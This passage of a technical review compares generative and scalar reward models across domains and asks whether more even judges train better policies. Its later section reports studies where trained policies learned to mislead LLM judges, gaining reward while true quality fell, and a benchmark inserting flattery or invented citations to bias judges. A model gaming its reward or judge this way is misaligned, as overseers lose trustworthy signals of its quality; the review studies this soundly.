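The remedies that need the fewest resources are worth trying first, but they only change how much influence each domain has. Patterning makes most sense when the developer can measure a cue's effect in each domain, because its worst side effect came from using a single target for all domains. Training specialist models suits a developer who has good data for each domain but finds that mixed training lowers accuracy.

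Code remains difficult for both methods tested on it. Patterning left Normal accuracy on code near chance. The student trained by specialists learned from about 24,000 code pairs, but its accuracy on RM-Bench's code domain was only 60.6 percent, up from 56.7 percent for its DeepSeek base model. A base model that is better at code, or a way to run the programs, would probably help more than another change to the training mixture.

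## Do generative judges stay ahead in tests by other researchers?

Generative judges do not reliably stay ahead of scalar reward models. They lead on questions with a checkable answer and on test sets unlike their training data. Scalar models match or beat most of them on prompts that call for a particular style, and match trained generative judges on legal work. Most of these studies compare average accuracy, which is a poor measure of domain bias. The results that are broken down by domain provide only weak evidence that generative judges perform more evenly across domains.

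### The same preference data for both types

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a controlled test. The researchers trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model and a generative model on the same 400,000 preference pairs from the public Unified-Feedback collection. Both models started from the same language model. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a smaller language model. The generative model reads two responses and outputs "A" or "B", without writing a critique.

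The first column of results below shows accuracy on 1,000 unseen pairs from Unified-Feedback. The others show accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources. The range is calculated from the four RewardBench scores.

| Base model and type | Familiar data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, scalar | 69.3 | 80.7 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 13.3 |
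| Llama 3.1 8B, generative | 66.8 | 88.6 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, scalar | 68.3 | 86.6 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 61.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, generative | 65.3 | 87.9 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 16.8 |

On familiar data, the scalar model scores 2.5 and 3.0 points higher at the two model sizes. Either difference alone could be due to chance with 1,000 pairs, but both favor the scalar model. On RewardBench, the generative model scores higher in every domain, by about 6 points on average.

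So the generative model does better on unfamiliar pairs, but its performance isn't consistently more even. Its range is smaller than the scalar model's at 3 billion parameters and larger at 8 billion.

The harmlessness results are also less favourable to generative judges than DeepSeek's. On the harmlessness part of another test set, HHH-Alignment, the generative model led by 1.6 points at the larger size and trailed by 4.3 points at the smaller. In DeepSeek's comparison, the generative judge led by 25 points on RMB's harmlessness pairs.

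The main confound is that the generative model takes both responses as input, while the scalar model scores each one separately. A scalar model that takes both as input would be the natural control. The generative model's lead can't come from written reasoning, because the model doesn't produce any.

The two types may also differ less than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues use label smoothing, which trains the generative model to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. If d is the difference between the model's raw outputs for the correct and incorrect labels, the loss becomes

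−log σ(d) + ε · d

where ε sets the amount of smoothing. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is a penalty on large differences. With ε = 0.1, their setting, the loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.9, which means a difference of about 2.2. Training then has no reason to push the two labels further apart, however obvious the better response is.

Smoothing alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench average only from 80.0 to 80.7. The full method, GRAM, reached 85.1. It adds a preliminary stage in which the model learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without any preference labels. None of the scalar models in the main comparison had this training, so GRAM's lead over them isn't evidence that generative judges are better than scalar ones.

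When the researchers added a text-generation objective to the scalar models' training, the larger model's average rose from 74.1 to 77.4, more than half of the way to the generative model's. This suggests that ordinary scalar training weakens language skills that a reward model needs. But the same change lowered the smaller model's average from 72.8 to 71.2, so losing those skills explains at best part of the gap.

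### Fourteen subjects with one standard of correctness

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of judge on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects. Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a model answers, here through best-of-N. All four judges started from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

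| | Judges the whole answer | Judges step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One probability that the answer is correct | A probability for each step, of which the lowest counts |
| Generative | A critique, then "Yes" or "No" | A written verdict on each step, stopping at the first error |

The generative judge of whole answers writes ten critiques of each solution. Its score is the average probability of "Yes" at the end of them:

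score = (1/10) · Σ P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Averaging probabilities also makes ties rare.

On maths alone, generative judges beat scalar ones and scoring each step helped the scalar judges, as earlier research had found. Across the 14 subjects, scoring each step no longer helped the scalar judges, and the generative judge that worked step by step fell behind the others. The generative judge that assessed whole answers did best overall, with no notable drop in any subject. This held for solutions from five language models, and the pattern was the same when the judges were built on two other base models.

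The researchers then tested the judges on medical and legal exam questions that weren't in the training data. Both generative types beat both scalar types.

They also trained each type on one subject at a time. The scalar judges did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, while the generative judges did only slightly worse and sometimes improved. A generative judge may therefore be the better choice for a subject with few labelled examples.

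This is the strongest outside evidence for generative judges, but it covers a narrower range of tasks than "14 domains" suggests. History and chemistry questions differ in content, but every question in the test has one correct option. Results could differ in domains that have their own standard for a good answer, such as fiction or refusing dangerous requests.

This result also appears to conflict with the five-model comparison at DeepSeek, where the Bradley-Terry model beat DeepSeek-GRM by 4.0 points on pairs drawn from MMLU-Pro. Differences in how the judges were built and used could explain this. Lee and colleagues trained their judges on MMLU-Pro questions with correctness labels, started from a model built for long reasoning, and averaged ten critiques. DeepSeek-GRM started from Gemma 2 and learned mostly from general preferences. In Mix-GRM's results, working through the problem helped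 most on questions with a correct answer, which fits this explanation.

The generative judges learned from critiques written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, whereas the scalar judges learned only from labels. Some of the generative judges' lead may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from writing critiques. The researchers also trained small add-on sets of weights instead of the full models and used no reinforcement learning, so a different training method might change the gaps between the two kinds of judge.

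The generative judge that scores whole answers took about 0.057 seconds per solution, roughly 114 times as long as a scalar judge, which took about 0.0005 seconds.

### Why judging single steps fails

A step-by-step judge has more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. Suppose it wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct steps, independently of one another. A correct solution with 5 steps then passes 86 percent of the time, but one with 20 steps passes only 54 percent. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that the error of step-by-step judges grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of whole-answer judges has an upper limit that doesn't depend on length.

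Some solutions also contain a wrong step that the writer later corrects. These made up 15.3 percent of the cases in a maths test with human-labelled steps. A judge that stops at the first error it catches will reject such a solution even though the final answer is right. The whole-answer judges did much better on them. To check that these judges hadn't memorised the answers, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. Accuracy dropped sharply, so the judges were using the reasoning.

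The training data further hurt the generative step-by-step judge. As in DeepSeek-GRM's first stage, the researchers discarded critiques with wrong verdicts. A step-by-step critique has to be right about every step, so it is more likely to fail on a long solution, and the filter therefore removed a disproportionate number of long solutions. It left 94,156 critiques for the step-by-step judge and 171,780 for the whole-answer judge.

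In subjects where the filter had shifted the lengths in the training data further from those in the test, the step-by-step judge improved less over a simple majority vote (a correlation of −0.625). A filter that keeps only correct judgements can therefore create its own domain bias by removing more examples from subjects with long solutions. Relaxing the filter kept more examples, as did having another language model correct the labels, but neither improved the judge.

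### When the prompt decides which style is right

Results look different when every response is acceptable and the prompt determines which one fits. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has 1,097 test items, each with four responses to the same request in different styles. For each response, language models wrote a new prompt that makes it the best of the four, so a reward model that always favors the same style can't do well. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal definition suits a prompt from someone drafting legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

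The test covers 24 combinations of model and scoring method. The best of them picked the right response out of four only 49.27 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. Here are some of the results for pairs, in percent:

| Judge | What it outputs | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | A scalar score | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
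| Qwen3-8B | The probability of "yes, this is good" | 71.3 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | A whole number from 1 to 10 | 51.0 | 33.4 | 39.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | A whole number from 1 to 10 | 63.6 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | A ranking of all four responses | 72.2 | 65.6 | 70.6 | 70.7 |

Zhou and Li conclude that generative models do much worse on writing than on chat, while scalar models decline far less, and suggest that long, varied texts distract the generative models. The scalar model loses 5.4 points from Chat to Writing, while Qwen3-8B loses 17.6 when it gives whole-number scores.

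Much of that difference probably comes from ties. The accuracy formula requires the right response to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as an error. If a judge gives four polished stories an 8 each, it fails every comparison without preferring a wrong response. That would explain why Qwen3-8B scored 33.4 percent on Writing, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The other output formats rarely or never produce ties. With these formats, scores drop from Chat to Writing by 8.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.6 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Generative models still seem to lose slightly more on Writing, but the difference is a few points rather than a dozen.

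A more serious limitation is that the generative models were general-purpose language models prompted to judge, with no training as judges, while the scalar models had been trained on preference data. The study therefore can't show how a trained judge that writes critiques, such as DeepSeek-GRM, would do on the same items. It does show that a small scalar model can do about as well as a prompted model almost 30 times its size.

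Domain names can also mislead. A low score in RMGAP's Reasoning domain is not evidence that a judge is weak at maths, because all the maths and code answers there are correct and the judge only has to match the style to the prompt.

RMGAP also differs from WritingPreferenceBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons that Ying and others released in 2025. Zhou and Li describe that benchmark as applying a fixed standard of writing quality. A judge that recognizes good writing but tends to overlook instructions could do well there and badly on RMGAP, so judges could rank in opposite orders on the two tests without the results contradicting each other.

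Each prompt in RMGAP also comes in three phrasings with the same meaning. The Skywork model ranked the four responses identically for all three phrasings in 58 percent of cases. When Qwen3-235B wrote out a ranking, it did so in 16 percent of cases, although its accuracy was almost the same. Some of this instability may come from the order of the responses rather than the phrasing, because the researchers shuffled the responses before each ranking.

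### A much lower score for DeepSeek-GRM

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, ran DeepSeek-GRM-27B themselves as a baseline for their own judge. It scored 79.2 percent on RewardBench, compared with 86.0 in DeepSeek's paper. These are their results for some of the models, in percent:

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general-purpose) | 57.7 | 78.8 | 65.7 |
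| Llama-3.3-70B (general-purpose) | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (general-purpose, reasoning) | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| ArmoRM-8B (scalar) | 55.8 | 88.4 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 56.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| JudgePanel, 14 billion parameters | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 |

In this re-run on four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM performs about as well as a general-purpose model a quarter of its size. Compared with ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, it scores about 9 points lower on RewardBench, the same on RM-Bench, and only about a point higher on both JudgeBench and PPE.

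Prompting and decoding are two possible reasons for the 6.8-point gap on RewardBench. DeepSeek-GRM is meant to be used with a long set of instructions that asks for principles first, and Qian and colleagues don't say which prompt they gave it. In DeepSeek's own experiments, leaving out the principles lowered the RewardBench score by 4.0 points, and using random sampling instead of greedy decoding lowered the average score over four test sets by about 2 points. Together these would nearly account for the gap, though the two effects may not simply add up.

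How ties were counted could also explain the difference. DeepSeek broke ties at random, so a tied pair counted as half right on average. If the re-run counted ties as errors, a tie rate of about 14 percent would lower the score by 6.8 points.

The results on PPE suggest that the re-run and DeepSeek's paper used different scoring rules. DeepSeek-GRM scores 38.3 percent on PPE's human preferences in the re-run, compared with 64.7 percent in DeepSeek's paper, and all 14 judges in the re-run score between 36 and 47 percent. Guessing between two responses would give 50 percent, so the re-run probably allowed "tie" as a third verdict, which also appears in JudgePanel's training examples. The researchers also dropped any output from which their program couldn't extract a verdict, so the judges may have been scored on different sets of items.

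They may even have used a different version of the model. The paper doesn't specify a checkpoint, and its list of baselines credits DeepSeek-GRM to an unrelated paper about reward models that are also called GRM. This looks like a citation error, because the paper cites the right source elsewhere.

The way the responses are presented seems unlikely to be the cause. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM with responses in pairs and as a whole list, and its best-of-N scores on RMB changed by at most 0.5 points.

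The re-run is therefore weak evidence of how accurate DeepSeek-GRM is with its intended instructions. It is stronger evidence that developers can't count on the published figures if they use the judge with a different prompt or scoring program. The low JudgeBench score is easier to believe, because DeepSeek-GRM also did badly on PPE Correctness in DeepSeek's own paper.

### What the written reasoning adds

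JudgePanel writes out a discussion between three simulated evaluators. Each gives a verdict, they respond to one another if they disagree, and a final judge decides. The model learned this from about 8,500 real discussions between larger language models, then from reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and useful changes of verdict.

Qian and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on other kinds of examples, so the comparison directly tests whether writing helps.

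| Fine-tuned on | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| One written critique per pair | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Several independent critiques and a vote | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Full discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |

A single critique adds 0.3 points on RewardBench and 1.4 on RM-Bench to a judge that outputs only a verdict. The discussions add 1.7 and 7.5 points. So an ordinary written critique may do little by itself, and the benefit may come from having to answer an objection. However, none of the four versions is scalar, so the results compare only ways of training a generative judge.

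### Adapting a judge with a few hundred examples

JudgePanel's developers also adapted it to each benchmark with 200 to 500 labelled examples from related datasets rather than the benchmark itself. They generated wrong answers where a dataset had only correct ones, then ran the panel of larger models on each pair. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the discussions that ended in the correct verdict, which took about five minutes per benchmark.

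This added 3.5 points on JudgeBench, 2.0 on RewardBench, 2.5 on RM-Bench and 1.1 on PPE. The gains are modest but required little data, since most of the benefit came from the first 500 examples.

Each of these benchmarks mixes several domains, so the experiment doesn't show how training on 200 to 500 examples from a single domain, such as code, would affect the judge's accuracy in that domain. It's also unclear whether adapting the judge to one benchmark lowers its accuracy on the others. A developer could avoid this by keeping a separate add-on for each domain, but would then need a reliable way to choose between them.

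Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on summarisation. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled summaries, GRAM scored 75.6 percent, close to the 77.8 percent of a reward model trained on all 92,000. GRAM's preliminary training made a large difference. In a separate test with 5,000 labelled summaries, a model without it scored 56.5 percent, one first trained on general responses but no summaries scored 67.4, and one first trained only on unlabelled summaries scored 74.7. Unlabelled text from the right domain can apparently replace many preference labels.

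### A specialist domain: law

In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. (*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, also from 2026, introduces a different benchmark with the same name.) Legal annotators wrote the criteria, a program or a language model scored the answers, and human annotators then checked each preference.

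| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General-purpose | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Trained generative judge | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | General-purpose | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 75.7 |

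The best trained generative judge and the best scalar model are practically tied overall. The generative judge's scores vary a little less across the five levels, with a range of 9.7 points compared with 13.5 for the scalar model. But its advantage on writing was measured on 124 pairs, which gives a margin of error of over 7 points.

Large general-purpose models lead the table, probably more because of their size and knowledge than because they generate text. But knowledge of law alone isn't enough. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, scored 74.7 overall and only 54.8 on writing.

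The base model also matters here. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 is far less swayed by style than the Qwen version on RM-Bench, but it scores 7.3 points lower on these legal pairs. One plausible reason is that Qwen models handle Chinese better.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode had little effect, raising accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points for four models and lowering it by 0.9 points for Qwen3-8B. Providing a correct reference answer helped much more, adding 8.3 points for Qwen3-14B and 8.2 for GPT-5.2. The reference raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 15 points on tasks such as sentencing prediction, but it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 on writing tasks. A legal draft can be good without resembling the reference, so a judge that compares the two too closely may reject it.

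Length is a possible confound here, as it was in PPE's code pairs. Chosen answers are a third longer than rejected ones on average, and nearly twice as long on decision tasks.

### Order of presentation and other biases

Any judge that reads two responses together can be influenced by their order, which can't affect a scalar model that scores each response separately.

Qian and colleagues measured how often judges changed their choice when shown the same pair of responses in both orders. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.3-70B picked the right response both times for 47 percent of the pairs and the wrong one both times for 22 percent. Its choice changed with the order for the remaining 31 percent. On RewardBench, its choice changed for only 11 percent of the pairs.

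Order bias therefore varies with the kind of task and seems to be worst where the judge has trouble telling which answer is right. Training can reduce it. JudgePanel's verdict changed with the order of the answers for 17 percent of the JudgeBench pairs, although training on discussions isn't necessarily the reason.

The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and average the results, as Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do. This doubles the number of judge runs and removes only the preference for one position. If a judge picks whichever response comes first, averaging gives a tie, which doesn't show which response is better.

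Order is one of 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. The others include preferences for long answers, confident wording, attractive formatting, invented citations and flattery. For each bias, the researchers start with 500 human-labelled pairs and add a misleading cue without changing which response is better. For example, they might add a citation of an authority to the worse response, or tell the judge that 90 percent of people prefer it. A second language model checks that the better response is still better after the change.

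The researchers count an error as bias only if the judge was right before they added the cue. Otherwise, a judge that simply can't tell whether 0.9 is greater than 0.11 would look biased. The same rule would help with domain bias, by separating errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by a cue.

The benchmark covers 11 generative and 7 scalar judges. Zhou and colleagues found significant biases in both groups and large differences between individual judges, so writing out a judgement doesn't protect a judge from superficial cues. Generative judges are also open to some biases that an ordinary scalar model avoids by design. For example, they may prefer the second response when a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" appears between the two, as if the second corrected the first.

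Generative and scalar judges can both improve when trained on examples that contain misleading cues. The researchers trained generative judges with reinforcement learning and scalar judges with a method that contrasts good responses with bad ones containing these cues. The training reduced the biases in both types and left general accuracy largely intact.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Domains | Winner | Main confound |
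|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Chat, difficult chat, safety, reasoning | Scalar on familiar data, generative on RewardBench | Only the generative model reads both responses together |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 subjects, plus medical and legal exams | Generative judging of whole answers | Generative judges learned from a larger model's critiques |
| Zhou and Li | Chat, writing, reasoning and safety, with style as the only difference | Scalar among small models; level with a much larger generative model | The generative models had no training as judges, and ties count as errors |
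| Qian and colleagues | Four benchmarks of mixed domains | JudgePanel, with DeepSeek-GRM near the bottom | Unknown prompt and checkpoint for DeepSeek-GRM |
| Huang and colleagues | Five levels of Chinese legal work | Large general-purpose models; trained generative and scalar judges level | Model size, and longer chosen answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 biases instead of domains | Neither type is free of bias | Added cues may be more obvious than natural ones |

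## Does a more even reward model train a better language model?

A more even reward model may train a better language model, but benchmark scores only loosely predict how well the trained policy performs, and no study seems to have tested the question directly. A direct test would train the same initial policy twice, using two reward models with equal average accuracy, one even across domains and the other strong in some and weak in others. Existing studies vary something else, such as the average accuracy, the prompts or the type of judge.

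### From benchmark score to trained policy

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results in both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests, including maths, code, factual recall and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the responses they selected. Scores in the Math domain predicted results in maths and programming especially well, so domain scores are informative here as well as averages.

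Under reinforcement learning, the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the performance of the language model trained with it was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before training, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse language models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models at about the DPO level. If a 19-point difference in a reward model's average accuracy has so little effect, moving a few points from one domain to another may not matter much. However, an average over nine tasks could hide a gain in one domain and a loss in another.

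Matching the reward model to the policy did matter. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Yet the Tulu policy performed markedly worse when trained with reward models built on Llama Instruct, even those with top scores on RewardBench 2. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts were unlike the policy's. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't remove the gap between matched and mismatched base models.

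A plausible reason is that best-of-N only ranks responses the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards new ones, on which a mismatched reward model may be less reliable. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than download the finished reward model.

They also cite Razin and others (2025), who found that training depends on both a reward model's accuracy and how widely its scores vary across a policy's responses. This supports the earlier point that small score gaps can weaken a domain's influence on training.

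### Training on chat, testing on maths

Policies trained for maths usually get maths prompts and an automatic answer check, while policies trained for conversation get chat prompts and a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the prompts from the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 prompts at a time, with the same PPO settings in every run.

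The prompts came from one of three pools: competition maths, questions with known answers from many subjects ("web"), or open-ended chat. The reward was either a check against the known answer or a score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that leads RewardBench 2. The scalar model did not receive the known answers.

The table gives results in percent. MATH500 and AIME are maths tests, and AIME is the much harder of the two. HumanEval and MBPP test programming. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model compares the policy's answers to open-ended requests with those of an older GPT-4 model.

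| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
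| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a reward model gave almost the same MATH500 accuracy as training on maths with checked answers (79.2 against 79.8 percent). The difference is three problems out of 500, well within the margin of error. Yet only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts, or roughly 220, were about mathematics or statistics. Skills also carried over from maths to programming. Training on the maths prompts raised HumanEval by 24 points, as much as training on chat did, although almost none of the maths prompts involved programming.

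In an analysis of wrong answers, chat training cut reasoning errors from 26.6 to 20.0 percent of the MATH500 problems. Better formatting doesn't explain the maths gain, because formatting errors were rare even before training (1.8 percent).

Most likely, the base model could already do much of this maths and needed only a little training to do it reliably. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts produced more than half of the full gain on MATH500, bringing the score to 76.4 percent. On AIME, chat training raised the single-attempt success rate by about half, from 7.7 to 11.7 percent. With 32 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose only from 33.3 to 36.7 percent, or from 30 problems to 33.

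In conversation, by contrast, AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2, and the best results required both the reward model and open-ended prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, gained much less on maths but still improved most on conversation when it trained on chat.

### How much harm does a weak domain do?

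The experiment supports the claim that a policy can get better at maths with very little reward for maths. It doesn't show that a reward model's weakness in maths hardly matters, because the reward model had little chance to reward wrong maths in the chat run. Only about 2,700 of the 61,440 responses it scored would have been about maths.

The reward model was also good at maths, scoring 77.6 on RewardBench 2's Math domain, where guessing gets 25. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models from the same series. The first two columns of figures below are Malik and colleagues' benchmark scores, and the rest are results for the trained policies.

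| Reward model's base | RewardBench 2 average | RewardBench 2 Math | MATH500 | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 69.4 | 78.6 | 58.4 | 54.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 73.2 | 80.0 | 61.4 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A difference of about 9 points in average benchmark score had no consistent effect on the policies, which agrees with Malik and colleagues' PPO results. But none of these reward models is weak at judging maths, so the comparison can't show how a weak one would affect the policies.

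These results seem to conflict with the advice to match the reward model to the policy. The policy was a Qwen model, but the Llama-based reward models trained it about as well as the Qwen-based one did. The Skywork models were trained on far more preference data than most reward models, which may make them more robust to unfamiliar writing. Either way, it seems better to test whether a mismatch causes problems than to rule out a reward model because of it.

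The runs on maths prompts are a closer test of a flawed judge's effect, because the reward model scored only maths in them. The policy trained with the reward model scored 1 point lower on MATH500 and 1.8 points lower on AIME than the one trained with checked answers. On OlympiadBench, another hard test, the policy gained 2.6 points with checked answers and only 0.1 with the reward model. This would make sense if the reward model's mistakes are concentrated on hard problems. But most of these figures come from single runs, and two runs of another configuration differed by up to 2.1 points on nearly every test.

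A reward model's weakness in a domain probably does more harm where the policy's skill depends on the reward model, as in conversation. Creative writing and safety may be similar, but Yin and colleagues report no separate results for either. The lack of safety results is more worrying because many scalar reward models score near chance on harmlessness.

### One reward or several?

Yin and colleagues also trained a policy on half maths and half chat prompts. When the reward model scored both halves, the policy scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. When an answer check scored the maths half instead, the policy scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

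The answer check's advantage in maths is fragile. A second run with the reward model alone reached 80.6 on MATH500 and slightly beat the answer check on AIME, 14.4 to 14.1. The run with the answer check still scored 6 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. That loss may be due more to scale than to the answer check itself, because the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the check's zeros and ones. This scaling also sets how much each domain influences training.

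Training in sequence avoids mixing the two scales. A policy trained first on maths with checked answers and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, though it had twice as much training in total. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was 48.8, well below the 61.2 from training on chat alone.

Large developers often combine answer checks with learned rewards. Yin and colleagues cite the production pipelines of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two model families from 2025, as examples. DeepSeek advises using rule-based checkers where answers can be checked, and OpenAI uses a separate reward for safety. None of these arrangements relies on one judge for every domain, though the examples date from 2024 and 2025, and practice may have changed since.

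### Rules can be uneven too

An answer check can also be reliable in one domain and poor in another. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3 percent of the maths problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. The share was 45.4 percent for questions from many subjects.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of two rewards. The first was a rule that gave 1 if the reference answer appeared in the response and 0 otherwise. The second came from a 7-billion-parameter generative model that was given the reference answer and the end of the response and judged whether they matched, without writing any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of test questions that the trained models answered correctly after 20,000 or 100,000 training examples.

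| Field | Rule, 20,000 | Judge, 20,000 | Rule, 100,000 | Judge, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 58.2 | 63.4 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| University: STEM | 27.3 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| University: social sciences | 28.0 | 34.6 | 18.2 | 38.5 |
| University: humanities | 31.4 | 31.7 | 20.5 | 39.3 |
| University: applied sciences | 23.5 | 28.0 | 13.4 | 32.7 |

With 20,000 examples, policies trained with the judge scored 0.3 to 6.6 points higher than those trained with the rule. With 100,000, the gap was 13 to 20 points, mostly because the policies trained with the rule got worse. Many correct answers don't repeat the reference word for word, so the rule probably rewarded the policy for matching strings instead of answering well.

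The judge raised accuracy in every field but didn't make the policy much more even. Across the four university fields, the range was 7.1 points with the rule and 6.6 with the judge. The results may also flatter the judge, since it learned from the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also graded the final test. (GPT-4o agreed closely with that grader when the researchers compared them.)

This is one of the few studies with policy results by domain, but its baseline is a rule-based reward, so it doesn't show whether a generative judge trains better policies than a scalar reward model.

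### Policies that learn to mislead their judges

In a closer comparison, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two types of judge from Qwen3 models (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). Direct scorers rated a response from 0 to 9 without written reasoning, much like a scalar reward model. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. Both types learned from the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger language model used as the gold standard, and the reasoning judges also learned to imitate its reasoning.

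After this training, direct scorers and reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard to a similar extent on a fixed test, but they affected policies very differently. Policies trained with direct scorers, even one with 14 billion parameters, earned rising rewards from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. A policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters kept improving by the gold standard.

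When the researchers read the responses, they found that the improvement wasn't real. The policies had learned to mislead language-model judges instead of meeting the request. They also misled GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had learned from. One such policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time in the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard test.

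The reasoning judges needed access to the gold standard's reasoning to produce these high scores, so they may have inherited its blind spots as well as its skill. Liu and colleagues also gave the direct scorers rubrics written by the gold-standard model, but the policies trained with these scorers still did badly. A judge that states good principles could therefore still be easy to exploit if it doesn't reason carefully about how they apply.

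This is a particular problem in creative writing because no answer check can expose it. It also weakens the evidence from other studies that use language models to grade open-ended answers. Yin and colleagues confirmed their ranking of policies with a second judge from another developer, Gemini 3.8 Flash. That offers some protection, since the two judges fooled in the Meta experiment, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, are both OpenAI models. Human ratings of a sample would be more convincing.

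A more accurate reward model can still be exploited. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) deliberately made exploitable responses more common in their starting policies. They found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation, which occurred only on hard prompts. If this holds more widely, the domains most at risk are those where the policy rarely earns a reward without exploiting the judge, and readers couldn't identify them from a table of accuracy by domain.

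### What written judgements cost

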